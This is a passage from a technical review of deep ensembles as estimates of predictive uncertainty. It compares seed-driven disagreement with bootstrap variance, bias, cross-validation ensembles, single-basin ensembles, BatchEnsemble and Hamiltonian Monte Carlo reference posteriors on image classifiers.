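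The theorem assumes that the model can represent the true distribution, that exactly one parameter setting is best, and that training gets close enough to the best fit for the remaining error to be negligible compared with the effect of sampling the data. Under these conditions, every seed leads to practically the same predictions, so the seed term is negligible and the resampling term makes up nearly all of the estimate. A dominant seed term is therefore a sign that the networks do not meet the theorem's conditions. For such networks, the proof does not show that either the bootstrap total or the seed term is correct.

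The results for different dataset sizes are consistent with this. If the conditions held, the slope of the resampling term on the seed term should increase as the dataset grows, because differences between seeds would shrink faster than differences between samples. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 0.21 with 5% of the images, 0.22 with 25% and 0.11 with all of them. Three values from one dataset cannot establish a trend, but they show no sign of the networks approaching the situation the theorem describes.

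Jain and Bates acknowledge much of this. They note that the theorem is only asymptotic, which weakens the link to Bayesian inference when data are scarce. They concede that correct specification and identifiability "can certainly appear tenuous" for deep networks. (A model is identifiable if different parameters always give different predicted distributions.) They still regard their results as a justification of deep ensembles.

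The seed term could still be epistemic. When many functions fit the data equally well, a Bayesian posterior also spreads its probability over them, and different seeds may lead to a similar range of functions. In the noise-free two-weight model, the posterior and the distribution across seeds were identical. However, that agreement depended on using the distribution of starting weights as the prior, and comparing seeds with resampled data cannot test whether this prior is reasonable.

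Jain and Bates also suggest that enlarging the ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting data would, since most of the measured uncertainty comes from training. The result of Huang and colleagues supports this for the procedural part of the error. But an ensemble of 50 would show about the same disagreement as an ensemble of five, apart from the small-sample bias, because disagreement estimates the spread of single networks. If training more networks on the same data can remove an error, the error is not due to a shortage of data, so high disagreement alone is a poor reason to collect more examples.

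### Errors that all members share

Jain and Bates's assumptions rule out bias, so their split has no place for it. *Position* treats bias as a part of epistemic uncertainty, because better knowledge could remove it, and shows how a deep ensemble mislabels it. As with the poor fits that Seitzer and colleagues found, a mistake common to all members enters the learned variance and causes hardly any disagreement. If f̂(x) is the predicted mean and σ²(x) the true noise variance, the learned variance tends towards

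$$\sigma^2(x)+\big(f(x)-\hat f(x)\big)^2.$$

Jiménez and his co-authors demonstrated the effect on a one-dimensional problem with

$$y=\sin\!\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right)+\text{noise},$$

where x lies between 0 and 1 and the noise variance is x⁴. On the left, the curve oscillates quickly and there is almost no noise. On the right, the curve is simple but the noise is large. An accurate method should therefore report mostly epistemic uncertainty on the left and mostly aleatoric uncertainty on the right.

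The deep ensemble's networks smoothed over part of the oscillation on the left. They predicted a large noise variance there, and their disagreement remained low. At x = 0.1, for example, the true function is about −0.93 and the noise variance is 0.0001. If every network predicted 0 at that point, the aleatoric estimate would tend towards 0.86 and the epistemic estimate would be zero. Increasing the training set from 50 to 500 points reduced the disagreement further, but the networks still failed to fit the function on the left and overestimated the noise there.

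Other work suggests that more flexible models can solve part of this problem. *JUCAL* (2026) accepts that ensembles from too restricted a model class count their shared error as aleatoric, but argues that this inconsistency disappears when the models are expressive enough. In particle physics, *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) reports a bias that ensembling could not remove and that only a more expressive network reduced significantly. *Decomposing and Assessing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Wind Power Forecasting* (2026) proves that the squared bias vanishes as data accumulate if the posterior converges to the truth.

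These results leave out errors that come from training itself. *Position* points out that limited data and regularisation (weight decay, early stopping and similar methods) can produce bias even when the network could represent the true function. A more flexible network would not necessarily remove that bias, and a practitioner with one finite dataset can't rely on a limit in which it disappears.

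Jiménez and his co-authors used the same synthetic problem to compare an ensemble's disagreement with the full variance. They generated 20 datasets and trained ten networks on each. With 100 training points, the average variance over datasets and seeds was 0.041, while a deep ensemble gave 0.007. With 500 points, the figures were 0.013 and 0.004. They attribute the shortfall to data variability, which the ensemble leaves out.

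That explanation probably accounts for only part of the gap. They also found that procedural variance exceeded data variance at almost every input. If this held with 100 training points, the procedural part alone would have averaged about 0.02 or more, roughly three times the ensemble's disagreement. Differences in training may explain some of the rest, since the reference networks made 500 passes through the data and some of the ensembles made as few as 50. Training the members on random subsets containing 60% of the data did not close the gap, since that ensemble's disagreement was even lower, at 0.006.

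The two papers largely agree about the variance. Both find that deep ensembles measure procedural variability, which is usually larger than data variability. Jain and Bates infer that ensembles capture most of the epistemic uncertainty, whereas Jiménez and his co-authors focus on what ensembles miss and also include bias. They disagree mainly about what "epistemic" should include. For a user who wants to know how wrong a prediction could be, it has to include bias.

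*Position* recommends treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty and checking for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge. Checking for bias separately is sound, but disagreement between members is not always a lower bound on the error of their average. For example, if the true weights in the two-weight model were (1, 1), there would be no bias at the input (1, −1). The members' variance there would still be 2, but the average of five members would have an expected squared error of only 0.4.

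### Cross-validation models compared with seed ensembles

Many practitioners already have models trained on different subsets of their data from cross-validation. *Lost in the Folds*, which found that seven of ten claimed deep ensembles were made of such models, also tests whether the difference matters by comparing five of them with five models that differ only in seed. The comparison uses three sets of medical images: pelvic MRI scans, abdominal CT scans and photographs of the retina. Each cross-validation model trained on 80% of the cases, and each seed-only model trained on all of them.

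The two ensembles outlined organs about equally well. The seed ensemble was better calibrated on all three datasets, with average calibration errors of 16.7%, 18.3% and 17.9%, compared with 19.3%, 19.6% and 19.9% for the cross-validation ensemble. On the CT and retinal images, the cross-validation ensemble's uncertainty corresponded slightly better to where experts had drawn different outlines. Neither ensemble was consistently better on images from other hospitals or with unusual anatomy.

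Calibration here describes the averaged prediction, so it doesn't directly test disagreement. The study tested disagreement separately by using it to rank cases for referral to a human, who would check the outlines most likely to be poor. The seed ensemble had a slightly lower error among the cases that were not referred, but the difference was not statistically significant on any of the three datasets. These results do not establish that disagreement between seeds identifies failures better than disagreement between cross-validation models.

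The seed-only models also had 25% more training data, so either the extra data or the different source of variation could explain their better calibration. Training models with several seeds on the same 80% of the cases would separate the two effects.

Disagreement among cross-validation models does not measure the full effect of collecting new data either. With five folds, any two models share three-quarters of their training cases, so they differ less than models trained on independent datasets would. Their disagreement combines procedural variability with part of the data variability. In both cross-validation and seed ensembles, disagreement does not reveal an error that all the models share.

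## Experiments on how networks from different seeds differ

Wilson and Izmailov's defence of deep ensembles depends on the claim that training from different seeds produces more varied functions than sampling around one trained network. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) tested this claim on image classifiers in *Deep Ensembles*, and much of the later work builds on their study.

### Weights and predictions

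On CIFAR-10, Fort and colleagues used two small convolutional networks, with test accuracies of 64% and 71%, and a deeper one, ResNet20, with 90%. They repeated some of the experiments on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and on ImageNet. For each pair of networks, they measured the cosine similarity of the weights, which is 1 when the weight vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They also measured disagreement, the fraction of test images that the two networks labelled differently.

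Checkpoints (copies of a network saved during training) from the same run had similar weights and mostly gave the same labels. Networks from separate runs had weights at nearly right angles and gave different labels much more often. The difference in labels is the better evidence that the networks learned different functions. The weights alone are poor evidence because two random vectors with many entries are almost always nearly at right angles, and because reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its function.

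Fort and colleagues then compared networks trained from new seeds with networks sampled around a single trained one. They used four sampling methods, which resemble common approximations to a posterior. One moves the weights in a random direction, and another applies dropout. The other two draw the weights from a Gaussian fitted to the weights in the last steps of training. One of these Gaussians is diagonal and treats every weight as independent, while the other is low-rank and captures the main directions in which the weights moved together.

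Raw disagreement would be misleading in this comparison, because a bad network disagrees with almost any other. They therefore divided it by the error rate of the sampled network and plotted the result against that network's accuracy a. For comparison, they worked out the disagreement d between a reference network of accuracy a* and a network whose errors are unrelated to it, with C classes:

$$d=a^*(1-a)+a(1-a^*)+(1-a^*)(1-a)\,\frac{C-2}{C-1}.$$

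The last term covers images that both networks misclassify but label differently. Suppose there are ten classes and the reference network is 90% accurate. A network that guesses at random disagrees with it on 90% of images and has a 90% error rate, so its score is 1. A network with 90% accuracy and unrelated errors disagrees with it on only 19% of images, but its error rate is 10%, so its score is 1.9.

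New seeds gave a better combination of accuracy and diversity than any of the four sampling methods, and the advantage grew with harder tasks and more powerful networks. Even so, networks from separate seeds were less diverse than equally accurate networks with unrelated errors would be. One reason may be that some images are hard for every network. *Let's Agree to Agree* (2019) found that networks with the same architecture learn a dataset's examples in much the same order, whatever their starting weights.

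Fort and colleagues used the network with 71% accuracy for the comparison on unfamiliar data. They drew five networks by each method, all trained only on CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles, and tested them on photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset.

| How the five networks were obtained | Divergence between their predictions on SVHN |
|---|---|
| Independent runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one network | 0.155 |
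| Checkpoints from one run | 0.153 |
| Low-rank Gaussian | 0.087 |
| Diagonal Gaussian | 0.034 |

Independent runs disagreed about two and a half times as much as the next best method and eleven times as much as the diagonal Gaussian. The published formula for disagreement is the same sum of KL divergences that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used, which for five members equals five times the mutual information. If the reported figures use this formula, the mutual information for independent runs was about 0.077 nats, and the maximum for five members is 1.61. None of the ten labels fits a house number, so this could be far too little disagreement. The experiment ranks the methods but has no correct value to compare them with.

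Each training run seems to produce its own combination of errors, although Fort and colleagues' use of "mode" for a distinct function may suggest that training chooses among a few alternatives. The evidence comes from Jordan (2023), *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, who trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times. If there were only a few possible functions, each would have its own set of mistakes, and an error on one image would help to predict errors on others. One test image was classified correctly by 36.2% of the networks and another by 60.7%. Both were correct in 21.8% of networks, compared with 22.0% expected if the two were independent. Of the nearly 50 million pairs of test images, only five departed from independence by more than two percentage points. An ensemble of five members is therefore a very small sample of the possible functions.

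### Initial weights and data order

Fort and colleagues varied the initial weights and data order separately and found that both contributed to disagreement, with the initial weights contributing more. Data order mattered more at higher learning rates. Jordan's literature review lists one study that also found initial weights more important and another that found the opposite.

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) suggest why the ranking is so unstable. They trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs (passes through the data), 100 times for each source of randomness, while holding the other sources fixed.

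| What differed between runs | Test images on which two networks disagreed |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | 10.7% |
| Data order | 10.6% |
| Random cropping and flipping of the images | 10.7% |
| Tiny numerical differences in the graphics processor's calculations | 10.5% |
| All of these | 10.7% |
| One bit of one initial weight | 10.6% |

Combining the sources gave no more disagreement than any one of them alone. This is because changing a single weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent was enough to produce almost the full effect (last row), so any source of randomness that alters the weights at all will do the same. A small language model behaved similarly, with 17.3% disagreement for new initial weights and 17.7% for the one-bit change. The exception was the easy task of recognising handwritten digits, where the one-bit change gave 0.30% and all sources together gave 0.56%.

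With longer training, the effect of a tiny change to one weight gets closer to that of a new seed. Jordan multiplied one weight by 1.001 at the start of training. After 128 epochs, the altered network disagreed with the original on 5.14% of images, compared with 5.19% for networks trained from different seeds. In short runs, the figures were 7.0% to 7.5% for the altered weight and about 8.5% for different seeds. Training length may explain part of the conflict between studies, since Fort and colleagues trained their smaller networks for 40 epochs at most.

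Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured when training is most sensitive to small disturbances. They copied a ResNet20 at a chosen point in training, disturbed one copy, and then trained both with the same data order and other random choices. Disturbing one weight at the start reliably led the copies to separate solutions. The same disturbance had much less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through training. Summers and Dinneen found nearly the full variation in accuracy when they introduced randomness after 50 of the 500 epochs. The results are compatible because Summers and Dinneen kept the randomness until the end of training, whereas Kwok and colleagues made a single change.

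These findings weaken the Bayesian reading of the starting weights as draws from a prior. In the two-weight model, members with nearly identical starting weights would make nearly identical predictions. Summers and Dinneen found this stability in linear classifiers, where one-bit changes never altered a test prediction, but adding a single hidden layer removed it. Their deep networks disagreed as much when the starting weights were practically the same in every run as when they differed. The width of the starting distribution therefore cannot explain the amount of disagreement in those networks, although it may affect training in other ways.

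Many networks now start from weights pre-trained on another task. Kwok and colleagues found such networks orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones, although longer pre-training sometimes made language models less stable. Stability in this sense does not guarantee similar predictions. In *Individual predictions matter*, Zech, Forde and Littman (2019) trained a chest X-ray classifier 50 times from the same pre-trained weights, changing only the order of the data. For a typical radiograph and diagnosis, the highest predicted probability was about twelve times the lowest. Averaging the predictions of ten networks reduced the standard deviation, relative to the mean, from 0.543 to 0.169. Independent runs would give 0.543/√10, or 0.172, so the variation between runs was almost independent.

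In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), only a new output layer was randomly initialised, and its initial weights contributed about as much variation in performance as the order of the training data. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) also found initialisation and data order equally influential. In its experiments, neither affected accuracy on familiar data, but changing either one altered accuracy on unfamiliar data by more than 90 percentage points in the most extreme cases.

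### Low-loss paths and shared basins

The loss usually rises sharply along the straight line between the weights of two networks trained from different seeds. Researchers call this rise a barrier. They have also found curved paths between such networks along which the loss stays low, and they call this mode connectivity.

Networks joined by a low-loss path can still make different predictions. Fort and colleagues constructed such a path by taking points on the straight line between two networks and adjusting each one to reduce the training loss until it reached a nearby low-loss solution. Accuracy stayed nearly constant along the path, but the predicted labels changed. The loss is a single number summed over all the examples, so many functions can have the same loss while making different mistakes.

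Two networks lie in the same basin if there is no loss barrier on the straight line between their weights. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, compared networks from one basin with networks from different seeds. Two ResNets from the same basin gave the same wrong answer on 19.7% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 10.5% for two from different seeds. The difference was smaller for a network with one hidden layer, at 24.5% and 18.5%. The same-basin networks were mixtures of the weights of two trained networks, which can be less accurate than the originals, so some of the shared errors may come from lower accuracy.

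Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is a Single Basin?*, asked whether ensemble members need to lie in separate basins. According to one hypothesis, sufficiently wide networks from different seeds would lie in a single basin if their hidden units were put in matching order. Reordering leaves every prediction unchanged, so the ensemble's members would disagree just as much inside one basin. But Lion and colleagues could not find an ordering that put five networks in one basin. On CIFAR-100, mixing the weights of the five reordered networks still lowered accuracy by at least 41 percentage points on average. Kwok and colleagues also found that reordering did not remove the barriers between their disturbed copies.

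Lion and colleagues then built ensembles whose members stay in one basin. They trained a ResNet20 on CIFAR-100 for 40 epochs, made five copies, and trained each for another 150 epochs with a different data order. After the first 40 epochs, training is stable enough for the copies to remain in the same basin. In a second version, they also used distillation, training each copy to imitate the predictions of one member of an ordinary deep ensemble. As a control, they added distillation to networks from separate seeds.

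| Five ResNet20s on CIFAR-100 | Average accuracy of members (%) | Accuracy of ensemble (%) | Gain from averaging (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate seeds | 73.44 | 78.15 | 4.71 |
| One basin | 73.53 | 75.92 | 2.39 |
| One basin, with distillation | 75.33 | 77.56 | 2.23 |
| Separate seeds, with distillation | 75.20 | 78.42 | 3.22 |

Without distillation, the single-basin ensemble achieved about half the usual gain, more than Fort and colleagues' experiments would suggest. Lion and colleagues attribute the difference to the starting point. Fort and colleagues sampled around fully trained networks, whereas the copies in this ensemble separated early in training.

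With distillation, the single-basin ensemble came within 0.6 points of the ordinary one. Lion and colleagues conclude that the diversity within one basin is in principle enough for comparable accuracy. However, the last column suggests that distillation narrowed the gap by making the individual members more accurate, since the gain from averaging them did not increase. The same pattern appears on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, where the gain was 7.5 points for separate seeds, 4.0 for one basin and 3.9 for one basin with distillation. The gain also did not increase for vision transformers, a different type of network, and distillation closed less of the accuracy gap for them.

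Lion and colleagues found that members' predictions diverged less as the members became more closely connected. An ensemble from a single basin can therefore be almost as accurate as one from separate seeds without its disagreement being an equally good measure of uncertainty.

### Snapshots and shared weights

Training M networks takes a lot of compute, so researchers have developed many substitutes that need less. One is the snapshot ensemble, which takes all its members from a single training run. The learning rate falls to zero so that the network settles into a solution, and the user saves a copy. The rate then rises again to push the network away from that solution, and the cycle repeats.

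Gillis and Trappenberg rate snapshots as more diverse than dropout but less diverse than independent runs. Summers and Dinneen saved five snapshots from each run of the usual length, averaged their predictions, and compared the averages between runs. Two such ensembles disagreed on 6.1% of images, compared with 10.7% for two single networks, 6.9% for two ensembles of two independent networks and 5.5% for two ensembles of three. By this measure, averaging five snapshots removes about as much randomness as averaging two or three independent networks. Fort and colleagues tested a related method that samples weights over repeated learning-rate cycles, and it also produced less diverse functions than independent runs.

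BatchEnsemble saves memory as well as training time by letting the members share most of their weights. Member i has two short vectors, rᵢ and sᵢ, for each layer, and its weight matrix is

$$W_i=W\circ r_i s_i^\top,$$

where W is the shared matrix and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. This amounts to rescaling the inputs and outputs of the layer. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, an independent member needs 262,144 weights of its own, while a BatchEnsemble member adds only 1,024.

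*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) compares BatchEnsemble with deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, using an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the divergence between members' predictions on ordinary test images, heavily corrupted ones and photos of house numbers.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.176 | 0.277 |
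| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.022 | 0.088 | 0.122 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.010 |

BatchEnsemble's members hardly disagreed even on house numbers, where the divergence between the deep ensemble's members was about 28 times as large. Its other results were close to a single network's. On ordinary test images, its calibration error was 0.032, compared with 0.034 for one network and 0.007 for the deep ensemble. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, four BatchEnsemble members had almost identical weights and gave almost identical labels, including on unfamiliar images.

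Zamyatin and colleagues also prove that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small part of the weights available to independent members. This is weaker evidence than the measurements, because the same is true of any method with far fewer parameters, and a small set of weights can still contain very different functions. But the measurements don't cover the larger networks and much longer training for which the original BatchEnsemble study reported better results.

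Another way to share weights is to train several output layers on top of one common network. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) reports that when these layers were trained to have dissimilar weights, the variance between members was orders of magnitude smaller than in a deep ensemble. Training them to make dissimilar predictions recovered much of the missing variance. That may make the ensemble more useful, but the amount of disagreement then depends on a penalty that the designer chooses.

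Separately trained networks sometimes differ little. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites earlier work in which diffusion models with different starting weights, or even different architectures, converged to similar functions and produced similar images from the same noise. The results for image classifiers may therefore not carry over to other tasks.

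### Disagreement compared with error

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* points out that an ensemble does not explicitly compare a new input with the training data. Its disagreement can reveal unfamiliar inputs only if the members respond differently to them, and users have to check whether they do. There is good evidence that image classifiers often respond differently to unfamiliar inputs. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNets on ImageNet and estimated the standard deviation of their accuracy, after removing the variation due to the limited number of test images. It was 0.034 percentage points for ordinary photographs and 0.257 for sketches of the same kinds of object.

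Networks from different seeds can vary even more in their ability to recognise unfamiliar images. In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained five networks of one architecture on ImageNet, and their accuracies ranged from 74.25% to 74.46%. But when they applied one method for detecting unfamiliar images to networks from five seeds, it mistook between 47% and 85% of such images for familiar ones, depending on the seed.

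A measure of epistemic uncertainty should show greater disagreement on unfamiliar inputs, but this does not establish that the amount of disagreement is right. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) come closest to testing the amount in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*. They trained pairs of classifiers on the same data with different seeds and found that the rate at which two networks disagreed on test images was close to the error rate of a single network. The error rate was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate. This is surprising because two networks with the same error rate could have a disagreement rate anywhere from zero to twice their error rate.

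Jiang and colleagues prove that the disagreement rate between two seeds equals the error rate on average if the votes of the networks are calibrated. Suppose 70% of seeds label an image as a cat and 30% as a dog, and that 70% of all images with this split are cats and the rest are dogs. Two random seeds then disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, and a random seed is wrong with the same probability. The proof assumes calibration and does not explain why training should produce it. The equality applies to averages over many images, and it can fail under distribution shift. It held approximately for many combinations of training and test images drawn from photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, but not, for example, when pre-trained networks were trained on photographs and tested on sketches.

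Even if the disagreement rate exactly equalled the error rate, this would not show that the disagreement is epistemic. Two binary classification problems illustrate why. In the first, every label is a coin flip. In the second, a fixed rule determines every label, but the training data do not reveal how it applies to new inputs. Suppose that in both problems the networks memorise their training labels, and that their confident predictions for new inputs vary at random with the seed. Two networks will then disagree on half of the new inputs, and each will be wrong on half. The mutual information is also the same in both problems, yet the uncertainty is entirely aleatoric in the first and entirely epistemic in the second.

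## Comparisons with accurately sampled Bayesian posteriors

Networks from different seeds disagree, but the experiments described so far had no correct amount of disagreement to compare theirs with. A Bayesian posterior provides one for anyone who accepts its prior. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample the posterior of a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, then measured how closely a deep ensemble of 50 networks and several faster Bayesian methods matched it.

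### Computing the reference

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the weights as the position of a particle on a landscape whose height is the negative log posterior, U(w). In each iteration, it gives the particle a random momentum m, simulates its motion in many small steps and proposes the end point as the next sample. Exact motion would conserve the energy U(w) + ½‖m‖². The simulation changes it by some amount ΔH, and the method accepts the proposal with probability

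$$\min\big(1, e^{-\Delta H}\big).$$

If it rejects the proposal, the particle stays where it was. This rule keeps the simulation error from distorting the distribution of the samples.

Short trajectories would give nearly identical samples. If a single weight has a normal distribution, its position and momentum, suitably scaled, move around a circle. After a quarter-turn, the position depends only on the starting momentum, which is drawn afresh for each trajectory, so the new sample is independent of the old one. Izmailov and colleagues used the trajectory length that gives a quarter-turn under the prior, which is πα/2 for a prior standard deviation of α. With their prior variance of 1/5 and step size of 10⁻⁵, one trajectory takes 70,248 steps.

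Each step needs the gradient over all 40,960 training images, which takes about as much computation as one epoch of ordinary training. The study ran three chains of 290 iterations and kept the last 240 of each. The chains took the equivalent of about 61 million epochs in total, compared with 25,000 for the whole ensemble. Each sample took about an hour on 512 specialised processors.

Stochastic-gradient samplers are much faster because they estimate the gradient from small batches of examples, as ordinary training does. The batches add noise that changes the distribution being sampled, and these samplers usually omit the acceptance step.

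Izmailov and colleagues had to change the usual training to sample the reference posterior. They replaced batch normalisation, which makes the prediction for one image depend on the others in its batch. They also omitted random cropping and flipping, because randomly altered images have no clear likelihood and therefore no clear posterior. The results therefore don't directly cover classifiers trained on altered images, which include most of those in practical use.

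### How close the ensemble came

Izmailov and colleagues compared averaged predictions in two ways. Agreement is the fraction of test images for which two methods give the highest probability to the same class. Total variation compares all the probabilities. For predictions p and q on n images, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{2}\sum_{c}\big|p_c(x_i)-q_c(x_i)\big|.$$

If one method predicts (0.9, 0.1) for an image and another predicts (0.6, 0.4), they agree on the class, but the total variation distance between their predictions is 0.3.

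The last row of the table compares one reference chain with the other two. The corrupted images are CIFAR-10 test images altered in 16 ways, such as by added noise, at five intensities.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Agreement (%) | Total variation | Accuracy, corrupted (%) | Agreement, corrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 83.4 | 85.5 | 0.190 | 71.0 | 72.0 |
| Deep ensemble, 50 members | 88.5 | 91.5 | 0.115 | 77.0 | 79.3 |
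| Variational inference | 86.5 | 88.8 | 0.136 | 75.4 | 75.5 |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin sampler | 89.3 | 91.5 | 0.110 | 78.8 | 78.0 |
| Same, with momentum | 89.4 | 92.0 | 0.109 | 78.2 | 79.0 |
| Same, with momentum and cyclical step sizes | 89.6 | 92.7 | 0.099 | 76.4 | 80.9 |
| Same, also rescaling each weight's steps | 87.5 | 91.0 | 0.111 | 73.4 | 79.7 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6 | 94.0 | 0.074 | 70.9 | 86.0 |

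The ensemble was clearly closer to the reference than variational inference was, although only variational inference is usually called Bayesian. The ensemble's agreement with the reference was about the same as the plain Langevin sampler's. Izmailov and colleagues write that the ensemble did better than two of the samplers on total variation, but in their figures it did worse than all four.

Ensembling closed 71% of the gap between a single network and a second reference chain measured by agreement, and 65% measured by total variation. On corrupted images, it closed 52% of the gap in agreement.

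The ensemble might have come closer to the reference with different training. Izmailov and colleagues tuned each method for validation accuracy, so the ensemble's weight decay did not necessarily match the reference's prior. In *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles*, Balabanov, Mehlig and Linander (2022) used the released reference samples and derived the weight decay from the prior. Their plain 50-member ensemble reached 92.5% agreement and a total variation of 0.100, about the same as the best sampler in the table. Other differences in training may have contributed to this result.

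Both measures compare averaged predictions, so they capture little of the disagreement between members. Balabanov and colleagues compared mutual information directly, but only on toy problems with two inputs, two classes and very small networks. They used ensembles of 1,024 networks and a reference of 8,000 samples. On their three datasets, the plain ensemble's average error in mutual information was about three to seven times as large over a wide region, mostly without data, as in the small square around the training points. A larger error far from the data isn't surprising, because mutual information is probably higher there. Still, the ensemble's epistemic estimate was least accurate away from the data, where users most need it.

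### Where the posterior did better and worse

The posterior was more accurate than the ensemble on ordinary test images. A single chain averaged 89.6%, compared with 88.5% for the ensemble, and Balabanov and colleagues found that all three chains together reached 90.7%. The posterior was also better at detecting unfamiliar images using the confidence of the averaged prediction. A random house number from SVHN received lower confidence than a random CIFAR-10 image with probability 0.881, compared with 0.853 for the ensemble. With CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, the two were almost equal, at 0.857 for the posterior and 0.853 for the ensemble. A method designed for detection scored 0.991 on SVHN, far above both.

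Even on ordinary images, the posterior was less well calibrated than the plain ensemble and tended to be underconfident. Balabanov and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.059 for the posterior and 0.028 for the ensemble.

On corrupted images, the posterior's accuracy fell to 70.9%, slightly below a single ordinary network and six percentage points below the ensemble. The posterior's greater uncertainty did not make up for its errors. Balabanov and colleagues report a negative log-likelihood of 0.879 for the three chains, compared with 0.647 for the plain ensemble, and a calibration error of 0.079, compared with 0.042.

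### Why a closer approximation can predict worse

Izmailov and colleagues trace the failure to the quality of the individual samples. Training moves the weights toward a peak of the posterior density, but when there are many weights, hardly any of the probability lies near a peak. For a standard normal posterior over 1,000 weights, the log density at a typical sample is about 500 nats below its maximum. Posterior samples therefore fit the training data less well than trained networks do. Averaging hundreds of samples more than makes up for this on ordinary images, but it may not when corruption makes each sample much worse.

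A smaller experiment on handwritten digits supports this. With strong noise added to the test images, an ordinarily trained network classified nearly 60% of them correctly, compared with about 20% for a single posterior sample. Izmailov and colleagues then sampled from the posterior raised to the power 1,000, which concentrates it around its peaks, and the gap closed. Changing the width of the prior did not close it. They expected the same change to the posterior to help on corrupted CIFAR-10 images but had not tested it.

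A second study led by Izmailov, also from 2021, gives a more specific cause. In images of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, so the weights attached to them have no effect on the training loss. These weights stay as random under the posterior as they were under the prior, so noise in the corners of a test image passes through random weights. The same happens with any combination of inputs that never varies in the training data.

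The two-weight model from the discussion of random initialisation shows this effect. Its only training input is (1, 1), so the difference between the two inputs is always zero during training. A posterior sample has weights (1 + s, 1 − s). If noise changes the test input to (1 + e, 1 − e), the sample predicts 2 + 2se. Weight decay removes s, so a network trained with it gives the same prediction for every e. The random parts cancel in the posterior average of this linear model, but they need not cancel in a deep network, because later layers transform them nonlinearly.

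Weight decay therefore makes the prediction robust by removing variation that would have indicated uncertainty. A method can predict well under shift because it ignores part of the epistemic uncertainty, so good predictions on corrupted data are poor evidence of an accurate posterior. Izmailov and colleagues similarly suggest that the gains of Bayesian methods on corrupted data may be a sign that these methods approximate the posterior poorly.

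Agreement with the reference is also a questionable goal on corrupted images, because a perfect approximation would reproduce the reference's mistakes.

### Doubts about the reference

No finite run can prove that a chain has visited every important region of the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues checked their chains with a standard diagnostic, R̂, which compares the variance of all chains pooled with the average variance within one chain. It is close to 1 if each chain covers the same range as the pooled chains. R̂ was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, but it was very large for some individual weights. They conclude that the chains mixed well in function space, though not in weight space. If so, a single connected region of weights contains many different functions, which fits what Lion and colleagues found, that ensemble members don't all need separate basins.

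In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the released samples and reached a less favourable conclusion. All three chains predicted the same class on 90% of ordinary test images, but on less than 60% for some kinds of corruption. To see how much of this disagreement could come from the limited number of samples, they simulated new chains by resampling the first one. These agreed on more than 94% of images in every test. The real chains disagreed far more often, so each had probably explored only part of the posterior, and further chains would probably find new functions.

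Their measure is stricter than Izmailov and colleagues' because all three chains must agree. It also includes the hardest corruptions, while the 86% in the table is an average over all of them. Even so, the distances in the table are measured from three long chains, which may differ from the true posterior. On ordinary images the chains mostly agree, so the ensemble's lead over variational inference is probably real. On corrupted images the chains are a much less certain reference.

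However, incomplete exploration is unlikely to explain the low accuracy under corruption. Combining the three chains raised accuracy over a single chain by about one percentage point on ordinary images, but only from 70.9% to 71.05% on corrupted images. If unexplored regions were the main problem, adding two chains should have helped more.

A reference posterior can be poor even on a small problem. In *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Sheinkman and Wade (2025) fitted networks with one hidden layer to 500 noisy points from a one-dimensional curve. As the layer grew to 2,000 units, the intervals from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for the underlying curve became too narrow. At test points in regions without training data, the intervals almost never contained the truth. Sheinkman and Wade suggest poor mixing as a possible cause. A prior that poorly matches the curve could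 also contribute, even with perfect sampling.

### Adding uncertainty around each member

A deep ensemble represents the posterior as a few points of equal weight. It would seem natural to replace each point with a distribution that also covers the weights around it:

$$q(w)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}q_m(w).$$

The variance of the predictions then has a part within members as well as the usual part between them.

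In the two-weight model with noisy observations at both (1, 1) and (1, −1), the ensemble had no spread, although the posterior variance of each weight was 1/3. A Laplace approximation, which sets the width of its Gaussian from the curvature of the log posterior, gives exactly this variance.

Fitting a Laplace approximation around each ensemble member can also count the same uncertainty twice. With only the observation at (1, 1), the predictions of members trained without weight decay already have the correct variance of 2 at (1, −1). The Laplace approximations add another 2, so the total variance is 4 instead of 2.

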